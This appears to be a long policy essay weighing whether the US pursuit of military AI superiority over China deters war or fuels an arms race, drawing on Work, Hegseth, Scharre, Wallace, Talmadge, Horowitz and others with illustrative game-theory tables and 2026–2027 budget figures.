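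But suppose the rival thinks it will lose 6 by waiting, perhaps because it believes Taiwan is drifting toward permanent independence. Attacking is now better than waiting whenever the chance of victory is above 20 percent, and the same lead no longer deters it. A larger lead could still work by pushing the chance below 20 percent, which is a reason to want overmatch instead of a modest edge. If the rival thinks waiting is as bad as defeat, however, no lead is large enough. These numbers are illustrative, but Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 shows that governments sometimes see their choices this way.

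### The danger of parity

Work accepted nuclear parity with Russia and China but did not want parity in conventional forces. The two cases differ because nuclear war would destroy both sides, even if one were slightly stronger. In a conventional war between equals, the result might depend on surprise, training or luck, and each side can persuade itself that these favor it. That is harder to believe when the other side is much stronger. Hegseth set the same goal of superiority in November 2025, when, according to the University of Arizona, he said that six priority technologies, including applied AI, would ensure that American troops "never enter a fair fight".

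Work drew his evidence from the historian James Lacey, who surveyed great rivalries from the ancient world to the Cold War. In Manea's summary, Lacey found that real or perceived shifts in power double the chance of war, and that shifts toward parity are the most likely to lead to one. Work thought Russia and China had already reached rough parity with the United States near their own borders in guided weapons and the networks that direct them, so he concluded that the United States should restore its overmatch.

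That inference goes further than Lacey's finding. Regaining a lost lead also shifts power, so if shifts are dangerous, regaining the lead is dangerous too, though perhaps less so than the original decline. The finding supports keeping a lead better than it supports regaining one, which Work was proposing to do. Waltz and other defenders of parity would also deny that equality is the problem.

### China's own offset

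Supporters also argue that restraint would concede the lead, because rivals are arming anyway. Work and Grant held that China had been running its own offset strategy since the 1990s, aimed at cancelling America's advantage in technology rather than in numbers. In the first of three phases, China would compete from technological inferiority. In the second, it would reach rough parity, which might let it deter the United States from intervening near its coast. In the third, it would gain outright superiority and push American forces back to the second island chain, which runs through Guam, or beyond.

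They estimated that Chinese military spending rose by at least 620 percent between 1996 and 2015 after inflation, or about 11 percent a year. From what China bought, they identified five lines of effort:

- acquiring foreign technology through espionage, and drawing on civilian industry;
- learning to cripple the networks that connect American sensors, commanders and weapons;
- building enough long-range precision missiles to strike effectively first;
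- keeping some weapons secret until war breaks out;
- leading the world in AI and using that lead for military superiority.

If they are right, a government in Jervis's stag hunt should assume that the probability of its rival holding back is well below one half, and so should arm. This conclusion requires a stronger claim about China's aims than Work and Grant made. They acknowledged that Chinese strategists do not describe such a plan, and asked only that analysts consider the possibility. The spending figures show that China was arming, but not that it would have armed as much against a less dominant United States.

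Work and Grant's own history suggests that American superiority partly caused the Chinese effort, which they traced to the 1991 Gulf War. They wrote that two later events accelerated it. In 1996 the United States sent two carrier groups toward Taiwan, and China could not track them. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Work told Manea that offsets "inevitably cause adversaries and competitors to react". He still favored a new one, presumably because the reaction to the last one had already happened and restraint would not undo it. That position is reasonable even if the United States started the cycle, but it gives no reason to expect the cycle to end.

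Restraint also gives up the lead only when one side practices it alone. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). If both countries keep to such a rule, neither falls behind because of it.

### Innovation and imposed costs

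If a country is going to compete, it does best to compete where it is strongest, which supporters think is technology for the United States. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) describes a precedent in computing. The Soviets bought and stole computer technology instead of creating it, while an American-led coalition embargoed it and President Reagan openly displayed the weapons it made possible. Such displays can force a rival whose tanks have become easy targets to protect them, replace them or accept that they are worth less.

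Work described a similar idea for missile defense, called Raid Breaker. When weapons are accurate, an attacker needs only enough missiles for one to get through. Work said that interceptors cost much more than the weapons they stop, and that Raid Breaker would succeed only if this were reversed. As a hypothetical example, suppose an interceptor costs $4 million, a missile costs $1 million, and each interceptor stops one missile. Ten more interceptors would cost the defender $40 million, and the attacker could cancel them with ten more missiles for $10 million. If a gun could stop each missile with a $100,000 projectile, the defender would spend only $1 million to stop those ten missiles.

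For cost imposition to succeed, the United States must invent better weapons than China, get them to its forces, and keep China from copying them cheaply. American companies are good at inventing, but the military has been slower to use the results. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, thinks the Pentagon has historically deployed too little AI.

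China must also be less able than the United States to bear the expense. This was a safer assumption about the Soviet Union, whose economy was much smaller. Work and Grant thought that China was already using the same method against the United States, by trying to make an American intervention in the Western Pacific prohibitively expensive.

### Offset-X Evolved

In *Offset-X Evolved*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI. They call overmatch, in the sense of a military large and capable enough to overpower any single adversary, "unattainable". They recommend an offset instead, so that the United States does not have to match China "ship-for-ship or missile-for-missile". But like Hegseth, they still seek superiority in speed. They say their plan would "maintain U.S. warfighting overmatch", and that overmatch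 now consists of the "velocity of adaptation".

One plan for superiority combines sensors, AI and autonomous weapons. In one example, an enemy launches anti-ship missiles at an American carrier group and ballistic missiles at an Army battery on allied soil. An AI system ranks the threats and proposes a joint response, which commanders approve or adjust. Fighters turn toward the launchers within seconds, ships fire interceptors, and the Army battery aims with data from Air Force radars. The AI lets American forces act faster than an enemy whose staff must coordinate each step. Large numbers of cheap drones would also "flip the cost curve" in America's favor.

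Lyons and colleagues would use these forces in peacetime too. Under what they call "dynamic deterrence", many autonomous vehicles would stay close to Chinese forces to counter coercion, reassure allies and learn from daily contact. They concede that this raises the risk of accidents and miscalculation but think the benefits outweigh the risk. They also acknowledge that a battlefield full of sensors, though it favors defense, raises the risk of preemption.

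Two parts of their analysis count against their conclusion. They open with an imagined 2027 war over Taiwan, which the United States loses. Its cheap drones work as intended, but tens of thousands are lost within days and American factories cannot replace them in time, while Chinese supplies seem endless. They use the scenario to warn about American industry, and their remedy includes spending at least 20 percent of each service's procurement budget on fast-improving technologies. But the scenario also shows how a country with better AI could lose the cost exchange to a country with more drone factories.

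They also describe modern battlefields as "largely defensive dominant". If so, two equal forces should both expect their attacks to fail, and parity is less dangerous than Work thought. Supporters of superiority could reply that the United States would have to cross an ocean under missile fire to help Taiwan, so it would face some of an attacker's difficulties even though its purpose was defensive.

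### Showing the lead and keeping it

A lead deters only if the rival believes in it. The Pentagon could test a guided missile in public, and the 1991 Gulf War showed what such missiles did to a Soviet-equipped army. An AI advantage is harder to display because much of it lies in software, and demonstrating the software would give Chinese observers a chance to study and counter it. If both countries hide their best systems, as Work and Grant believed China was doing with some of its weapons, each may overestimate its chances of winning, which is the mistake overmatch is supposed to prevent.

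The lead must also last. Work and Grant write that guided weapons gave the United States a dominant advantage over regional opponents for more than two decades. In *Offset Strategies & Warfighting Regimes* (War on the Rocks, 2014), Shawn Brimley wrote that the benefits had "largely run their course". Work did not expect AI to provide as lasting an advantage, because private companies drive its development and all competitors can get the technology. He wanted the United States to be the "fast leader" among many "fast followers".

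Rivals may be able to follow an American lead very quickly. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to break into Pentagon systems because they can copy the reasoning of the public AI models beneath them through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models shortens the American delay, but a rival can start copying the models on the day they are released.

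A short-lived lead can still deter, since a rival that expects its chances to improve may decide to wait. But the United States would have to regain the lead with each generation of technology, and Work expected that competitors would sometimes develop the new technology first. If parity invites war, as he argued, every period without the lead is dangerous.

### Hasik's objection

James Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, did not think better technology amounted to a strategy. In *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018), he argued that any good strategy needs "an economical theory of victory", an account of how a country can use its resources to reach an acceptable end to a war with sacrifices it can bear. He thought a real offset would concentrate on things the United States did well and China could not do. He doubted that AI qualified, given China's access to commercial technology.

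Hasik also asked "who is offsetting whom", since China may gain more than the United States if both have intelligent precision weapons. American expeditions depend on ports, supply depots, airbases and aircraft carriers, which are all good targets for such weapons. He compared this with HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, which made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so almost gave Germany hope of catching up.

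His alternative was a distant blockade of China's sea trade, which would keep American ships farther from Chinese missiles. It would aim to use geography and existing American forces to wear down the Chinese economy until both sides accepted a stalemate and something close to the previous status quo.

Supporters argue persuasively that a blockade would work too slowly. In the scenario that Lyons and colleagues imagine, China needs "only days" of disrupted American logistics and communications to gain the advantage. A blockade would take much longer to hurt China, and by then the United States might have to dislodge an army that already held Taiwan. Their plan also includes the kind of theory of victory Hasik wanted, which is to prevent a quick Chinese success and then replace losses faster and more cheaply than China can.

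The arguments for seeking superiority are less convincing about whether the United States has a lasting advantage in AI. Work, like Lyons and colleagues, accepts that individual advances will not last and relies on the American military to adapt faster than its rivals. Yet in the 2027 scenario, software repairs take weeks to plan, test and approve while the fighting moves on. Hegseth's plan to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt" is meant to fix this, but it also creates pressure to shorten testing.

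## The case that seeking superiority makes everyone less safe

Critics of overmatch argue that the goal of superiority starts a chain of events that ends in pressure to shorten testing. A state declares that it must stay far ahead. Its rival plans for the worst case, then builds similar weapons or finds other ways to cancel the advantage. Both sides come to rely on faster machines, so commanders have less time to judge a warning, and both give up safeguards that would slow them down. Each step depends on an assumption that may not hold for military AI.

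### A goal with no stopping point

Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security, criticized overmatch in The Nation about a year after the White House made it official policy. He contrasted it with the containment of the Soviet Union, which could succeed and end. Overmatch requires a "perpetual struggle for dominance" because a country's competitors are also improving. Klare expected those competitors to keep finding ways around American advantages while the United States drained its economy trying to stay ahead of them all.

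Klare also objected that overmatch abandons reciprocity. American and Soviet leaders detested each other but still met to manage dangers they shared. He thought overmatch left rivals only a subordinate position, which China and Russia would never stop trying to escape.

This argument assumes that a rival might accept rough equality but will not accept a permanent American lead. History only partly supports that assumption. In 1922 Japan agreed by treaty to a battle fleet about three-fifths the size of the American one, and it stayed in the treaty system until 1936. But the treaty fixed the ratio, so Japan knew how far behind it would be. Hegseth's memorandum on military AI sets no such figure, and it is hard to imagine what the figure would measure.

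Superiority is also a hard goal to give up. Since the 1970s, American planners have treated better technology as the source of military superiority, first with precision weapons, then with computer networks and now with AI. Planners who believe this will see a rival's progress in AI as a threat to their whole way of fighting, whatever the rival means to do with it. If so, politicians cannot end the race by describing it differently. The Pentagon, for example, promised not to dominate China but kept its plan for AI dominance.

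### Planning for the worst case

Chinese officials say they object to any country's dominance in AI. *AI should not be owned by major countries* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". She was speaking about AI in general rather than weapons, and a government that hoped to take the lead itself would also have reason to say this.

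Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and accused the United States of "weaponising and militarising AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao does not speak for the Chinese government, but he described the reaction that critics of overmatch expect.

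A state plans for the worst when it cannot tell how far ahead its rival is or what the rival will do with its lead. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that arms races become especially unstable when a new technology seems both imminent and decisive. Each side makes special efforts not to fall behind, sees the other doing the same, and speculates about what it does not know.

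In the earlier arms race example, each side responded to the other's purchase by spending half as much, so the race died out. Suppose instead that neither side can measure what the other has bought, and that to be safe each assumes it is worth 2.4 times its real value. Spending of $100 then leads to a response of $120, which leads to a response of $144, and the race grows. Any overestimate by more than a factor of two has this effect, even though neither side has become more hostile. The numbers are invented, but a factor of two is not a large error when estimating the value of software.

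### Why software is harder to watch than tanks

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and even experts measure its abilities imprecisely. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both could enter a war expecting to win. If one had secretly broken into the other's networks, the other might already have lost without knowing it.

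Software also changes quickly. An update could give a thousand drones a new ability overnight, while doubling a tank force takes factories and years, which gives a rival time to notice and respond. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a checkbox on the operator's screen. The two look identical from outside. No state would let foreigners inspect the software that runs its weapons, and if one did, it could change the software back minutes after the inspectors left. A cautious rival therefore has to prepare for what the drones might be able to do after an update, as well as for what they can do today.

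It is also hard to tell whether the software is meant for attack or defense. Jervis's way of reassuring a rival, buying only defensive forces, works poorly if the same program can also serve an attack. Altmann and Sauer give the example of a defensive gun that automatically returns fire at whoever launched a shell.

Official assurances do not help much either. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) found that governments and manufacturers are often vague about how autonomous their weapons are. "Human in the loop" once suggested hands-on remote control, but it can now mean that a person presses a "go" button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why. A government's honest promise to keep a human in the loop could therefore give its rival almost no information about how much control that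 person has.

A government that cannot see a rival's lead may underestimate or ignore it, so uncertainty does not always cause alarm. The American case is more worrying because the Pentagon publicly seeks dominance but keeps its capabilities mostly hidden, so a Chinese planner knows the aim but cannot check how close the Pentagon is to achieving it.

As a partial remedy, Altmann and Sauer suggest that weapons carry a recorder, which they call a "glass box", to store the data passing between the machine and its operators. If someone suspected that a weapon had attacked without human control, its owner would give the encrypted records to an international body. The records could show whether a state had broken a rule, but rivals would not learn from them how good the state's software was, so they would do little to reduce worst-case planning.

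### Answering in kind or in other ways

If China could not respond, American superiority might bring the stability its supporters expect. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes the letter but disputes that "arms race" is the right term for what countries are doing.

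Critics can cite HMS Dreadnought as a precedent. According to an article in War on the Rocks, other countries responded to the new British battleship by spending much more on their own navies instead of accepting British mastery. The article uses this history to question whether the Third Offset would turn out differently.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues have good evidence that rivals can keep up, at least in drones. The maker of the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, specifies an onboard computer capable of 100 trillion operations per second. When they wrote, American export controls on chips started at 4,800 trillion, 48 times as many. A drone's computer has to be small and use little power, so blocking sales of the most powerful chips does not keep other countries from building such drones. At least 16 countries already had loitering munitions, which circle over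 an area until they find a target and then crash into it.

The evidence is weaker for AI-assisted command. Programs that plan campaigns may need large language models, which run on big clusters of scarce chips. Export controls could slow a rival more in this area, although the rival might still steal or copy the models.

A rival can also respond without matching the weapon. Gao suggested that China's control of rare earths, minerals used in many electronic components, could limit what the United States builds with its AI. Connecting every sensor to every weapon also gives an intruder more ways in, so a country with worse command software might do better to hack the American network than to build its own. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that weaker countries will turn to terrorism and assassination, because they cannot deter an opponent by killing its soldiers if it fights with machines.

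### More clashes and less time to judge them

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe a danger that does not depend on an arms race. Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die. If machines do the fighting, small clashes between major powers become easier to start, and some may escalate. Better engineering would not help, because more capable machines let a government risk fewer soldiers.

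Using uncrewed machines can also make it easier to back down. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate. He might have found that harder to say if the aircraft had carried a crew. Autonomous weapons could therefore cause more incidents but not more wars, though it is not clear whether the ease of backing down would outweigh the added incidents.

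Speed is a more serious problem. Altmann and Sauer imagine two drone swarms close together during a political crisis. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, so it might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket flame and fire. The other swarm fires back, and the exchange spreads before anyone understands what started it. Neither country could have tested for this, because neither has the other's software.

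Programs have already interacted in ways their owners did not intend. In 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon kept reacting to each other until a biology textbook cost $23.7 million. High-speed trading programs contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. The crash stopped when automatic rules suspended trading, but no authority can do the same for a battle between two countries.

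During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems raised several false alarms about nuclear attacks, once because someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Officers had time to check and find the errors because even the faster missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

Militaries can eliminate those minutes only by taking people out of the decision. In 2016 Robert Work said that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only in fields that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber warfare. But he conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate those decisions to machines. His remark makes the critics' prediction plausible but does not confirm it.

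Altmann and Sauer also acknowledge that a runaway exchange requires two swarms, so it would not happen if only one country had them. A supporter of overmatch could call that a reason to stay ahead. Altmann and Sauer answer that the lead will not last, because software is easy to copy and steal.

### Trading safeguards for speed

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give a reason to expect that racing makes AI less safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn how each generation of systems fails before the next replaces it. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work, but the same reasoning applies to a targeting program that the Pentagon replaces every month instead of every two months.

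The argument depends on safeguards taking more time than they save. That is not always true of weapons, since a drone that attacks its own side gives that side no advantage. Altmann and Sauer note that the risk of such accidents gives militaries their own reason to keep people in control. Competition is more likely to weaken safeguards against rare failures, because a commander may never see such a failure before a war.

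### Would the rival arm anyway?

Supporters of superiority can reply that if China wants to take Taiwan or push the United States out of the Western Pacific, it will build military AI whatever the United States does, and American restraint would only help China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a Prisoner's Dilemma like the one described earlier, in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the value of both racing to 1 because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting control. With these values, a side gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

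But it is still better against a rival that races (1 against 0). On these payoffs alone, a government should hold back only if its restraint changes what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that it would, since racing persuades opponents that they must race too. They take no position on what to do about an opponent that is certain to race regardless. Three cases with their payoffs and invented probabilities show how much depends on this:

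| Chance the rival holds back if we do | Chance it holds back if we race | Value of holding back | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 60% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Restraint is better in the top row, where the rival responds strongly to what we do. In the bottom row the rival ignores us, and racing is better even though the rival is more likely than not to hold back. The payoffs would be different for drones than for AGI, where they include the possible extinction of humanity, but we would still need to ask how strongly the rival responds to what we do.

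Several kinds of evidence could help show whether American policy caused China's military programs. If the Chinese programs began before the American ones, or kept growing at the same rate after the United States announced its own, American policy probably did not cause them. If China buys jammers and decoys designed against a particular American system, that suggests a response to it, whereas landing ships for an invasion suggest an aim that China would have anyway. Internal planning documents would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

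This evidence doesn't fully show whether China is acting from fear or ambition, because a country that plans to attack Taiwan also needs to defeat American drones. The most informative test would be to offer China equal, checkable limits on something in which it leads, such as the mass production of drones. A government that wanted to win a war would have reason to refuse limits that a frightened one would have reason to accept. A refusal would still be ambiguous if China doubted that anyone could check American software.

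The critics' case depends on how much American policy adds to a Chinese effort that would exist in some form anyway, so they do not need to show that China would disarm if the United States held back. Even an ambitious government has a limited budget and other uses for it, and may build faster or test less when its opponent says it intends to dominate.

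## The view that the effect depends on conditions

Some scholars think that seeking superiority can help or harm stability, depending on the conditions. Paul Scharre of the research institute CNAS draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argued that making a rival less secure is not obviously harmful, since it might deter an aggressor. It becomes harmful if the rival responds and both sides end up worse off. Glaser thinks a state should sometimes arm even though it expects a response, but sometimes does better by holding back.

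### Scharre's arms race test

In 2021 Scharre argued that there was no AI arms race. He wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine, not a weapon. Countries may be racing to adopt it across their economies, and he thought a lead there would probably matter more in the long run than better weapons. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but rose only 7 percent in Russia. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900. If AI has similar effects, a country with the best drones could still fall behind countries that adopt AI more widely across their economies.

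Scharre also applied a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace considered two countries to be in an arms race if competition between them, rather than domestic politics, makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. They must also have roughly comparable strength and closely connected defense policies. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25.

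The United States and China arguably met the conditions on strength and connected policies, but Scharre thought they clearly did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 percent of the total. Wallace's measure concerns the whole military budget, which would have risen by only 0.7 percent if the Pentagon had doubled its AI research in one year and cut nothing else.

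Many specialists agree with him about AI in general. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though they accept that it could include a race in military applications. Kempkey and colleagues go further, writing that arms race dynamics are already observable. They cite the spread of battle-tested AI and an exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

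### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

American budget requests have become much larger since Scharre wrote. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for aircraft, according to Breaking Defense (2025). It asked for another $3.1 billion for defenses against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). For fiscal 2027, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including more defenses against drones. The total therefore rose 4.5-fold, from $16.5 billion to $74.2 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists another $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal".

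| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of Pentagon budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 request | Autonomy and counter-drone weapons | $16.5 billion | 1.6% |
| 2027 request | Autonomy, counter-drone weapons and the AI Arsenal | $103.7 billion | 7.2% |
| 2027, regular appropriations only | The same | At most $21.6 billion | About 2% |

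The rows cover slightly different things, but that doesn't explain such a large change in scale. The full 2027 request is also 44 percent above the budget Congress enacted for 2026. With inflation at about 3 percent, that is real growth of roughly 40 percent, far above Wallace's upper figure.

Some of the jump comes from accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion "consolidates" all of the department's work on unmanned systems, including training and maintenance. The 2026 figure is also uncertain, because Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, had to search hundreds of separate entries to trace it. The Department of War also calls the $53.6 billion a "multi-year investment". If it spent the money evenly over four years, the annual total for drones and counter-drone weapons would still be $34 billion,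 about double the 2026 request.

A larger difficulty is that Congress may not provide the money. Nearly all of the $53.6 billion would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that received $225.9 million in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the increase as apparently the largest in one year for any defense program or office. But the Pentagon asked for only $1 billion of the group's money through regular appropriations. It wanted the rest, and all of the AI Arsenal's money, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority.

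The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have backed only the $1 billion. In November 2026 Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and that the defense total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). That would mean almost no growth over 2026. Coons belongs to the minority party, but Republicans have doubts too. The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for lasting needs with one-time money and notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed them.

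Wallace's test also requires knowing why spending is growing. Pentagon officials mainly cited the war in Ukraine to justify the drone money, and the Department of War promised that its investments would create hundreds of thousands of jobs. Competition with China may also have contributed, but these other reasons make it harder to name China as the cause.

China announced increases of 7.2 percent in its official defense budget in 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for a race. The official budget omits some military spending, and China publishes no total for military AI. Work and Grant's estimate of 11 percent a year between 1996 and 2015 would exceed that threshold, but American spending did not keep growing at that rate over the same period, so the growth was not mutual.

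Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds, though his reasons are now weaker. If Congress funded the full request, the sums would be too large to dismiss. His point about general-purpose technology also applies poorly to the new money, most of which is for drones and counter-drone weapons. The United States and China would be in a race by Wallace's definition if Congress funded the American surge and China's spending accelerated in response.

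### Competition that budgets do not show

Scharre thought the competition could be dangerous even without an arms race, because a security dilemma could make war itself worse for everyone. In the First World War, for example, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both armies then suffered from gas, and neither gained much by it.

He allowed that "arms race" might fit in the sense biologists use, where predator and prey both become faster and neither gains on the other. Militaries could likewise automate more and more decisions just to keep pace. This would not necessarily cost much, so Wallace's test would not detect it. Hegseth's rule that "speed wins" describes this kind of competition more closely than a contest over budgets.

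Scharre also accepted that fear of losing a race could lead militaries to cut corners on testing. He advised governments not to talk about an "AI arms race", because this might encourage other countries to take shortcuts. Hegseth used the phrase in his January 2026 memorandum.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace thought that arms races made disputes more likely to become wars. He studied 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with 3 (4 percent) of the other 71.

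Critics soon pointed out that he had counted each pair of opponents in a war as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of his examples. Paul Diehl counted the disputes again in 1983, using a different measure of military buildups. He found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars, and that about three quarters of the wars did not follow one. In the 1990s, Susan Sample used data that ran to 1993 and found that mutual buildups made escalation between major powers more likely before the Second World War but not after it. Nuclear weapons are a likely reason for the change.

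These studies all started with disputes, so they could not show whether arming prevents disputes, as advocates of superiority predict. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead started with pairs of rival states between 1816 and 1993 and looked for arms races whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars than rivals that did not, which is evidence against the idea that mutual arming generally deters.

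But hostility could cause both the arms and the wars, which would make racing appear to cause war even if it didn't. To see how large this illusion can be, suppose rivals go to war 20 percent of the time and other pairs of states 1 percent of the time, and that racing doesn't change either rate.

| | Pairs that race | Wars among them | Pairs that do not race | Wars among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
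| 100 pairs of rivals | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 other pairs | 100 | 1 | 900 | 9 |
| All pairs | 150 | 11 (7.3%) | 950 | 19 (2.0%) |

In the bottom row, states that race go to war more than three times as often, even though racing has no effect. Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes this source of error, but the most hostile rivals may both arm faster and fight more.

In 2011, Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that the link between arms races and war depended heavily on rivalry, and that racing raised the risk of war mainly in the later stages of long rivalries. This is only partly reassuring about the United States and China, which are already rivals. Sample's result for the years after 1945 is more encouraging, but it rests on a small number of nuclear-armed pairs, none of which had military AI.

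### Talmadge on technology and escalation

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge used evidence from the Cold War to argue in 2019 that new weapons can cause a war to escalate by themselves, but more often serve political and strategic choices that leaders have already made. A technology may be necessary for a certain kind of escalation but not enough to produce it.

The U.S. Navy's plans in the 1980s illustrate the difference. In a conventional war with the Soviet Union, the Navy intended to hunt Soviet missile submarines, which could have made Soviet leaders fear for their nuclear deterrent. Better sonar and quieter submarines made this plan possible, but the Navy still had to choose it and could have used the same equipment only to protect convoys.

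If Talmadge is right, military AI will be most dangerous in the hands of leaders who already want options for escalation, and banning one system may just lead them to seek another. Her argument also gives some support to critics of overmatch, because seeking superiority is a political choice that shapes which weapons a country builds. The argument is less convincing for accidents. If two drone swarms start firing at each other because of a software error, no leader has chosen to escalate, and the technology itself is a cause.

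### Horowitz on trust in machines

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, focuses more on what users believe AI can do than on what it can do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he argues that pessimists and optimists about AI in nuclear forces may both be right, at different points in the life of a technology. Pessimists fear false warnings, accidents and decisions made too fast. Optimists reply that militaries want weapons that work and don't want to lose control of nuclear ones, and that software that detects a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think.

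People often think a new technology works better than it does. The danger then is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Those participants did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments. Horowitz attributes the 2003 attacks by American Patriot missile batteries on friendly aircraft to the same kind of overconfidence.

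Even a very accurate nuclear warning system deserves less trust than it seems to. Suppose a system gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and a real attack comes once a century. Over a hundred years, the system would produce about 36 false alarms and one true one. An officer who thinks of the system as 99.9 percent accurate might believe an alarm that has about a 97 percent chance of being false.

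As the technology improves, trust in it may lag behind. Earlier accidents and disappointments make people distrust a system that now works well. Horowitz calls this the trust gap. His historical example is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading and repeating ones. More recently, surveys found that soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore software that could have exposed a false warning.

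With enough experience, beliefs about a technology come to match its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. He allows that some technologies skip parts of this process, as DVD players did by improving steadily without much hype. Training can reduce overconfidence early on, while a bad accident can turn an organization against a technology altogether. He also thinks a little excess distrust may be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

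Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when progress is moderate. Militaries will not field the systems if progress is slow, and fast progress may make the systems reliable before they can do much harm. At a moderate pace, enthusiasm may be enough for militaries to adopt unreliable software. An attempt to stay far ahead could prolong the period when such software is in use. If each new model fails in different ways, Hegseth's 30-day deadline may make users replace a model before they have learned when to doubt it.

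### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz's other main claim is that a country's incentive to automate its nuclear forces depends on its second-strike capability. A country that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from automation and would take on new risks of error. A country that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war has more reason to accept those risks. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an extreme example of automation driven by this fear. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to retaliate. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

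Horowitz thinks this reasoning helps explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of the nuclear forces. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a person aboard the new B-21, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia, by contrast, has discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers, and President Putin has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, now called Poseidon.

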